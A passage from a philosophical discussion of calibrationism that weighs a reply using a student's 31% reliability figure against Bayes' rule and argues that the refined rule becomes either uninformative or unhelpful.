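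A defender of calibrationism can reply that the student should have measured reliability by how often their "false" answers are right on a test like this one, which is 31% of the time. Matching confidence to that figure gives the same result as Bayes' rule, so the objection defeats only a crude version of the view.

But the reply makes the rule much harder to follow. The student needs to know how reliable they are on each kind of answer, which may also depend on the subject, how quickly the answer came and how tired they are. If they take account of everything they know, their expected reliability on this answer is the same as the chance they should give it, so the rule no longer tells them how to find that chance. If they use only their usual mark, they will be like Daniel, who is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which of his answers to check.
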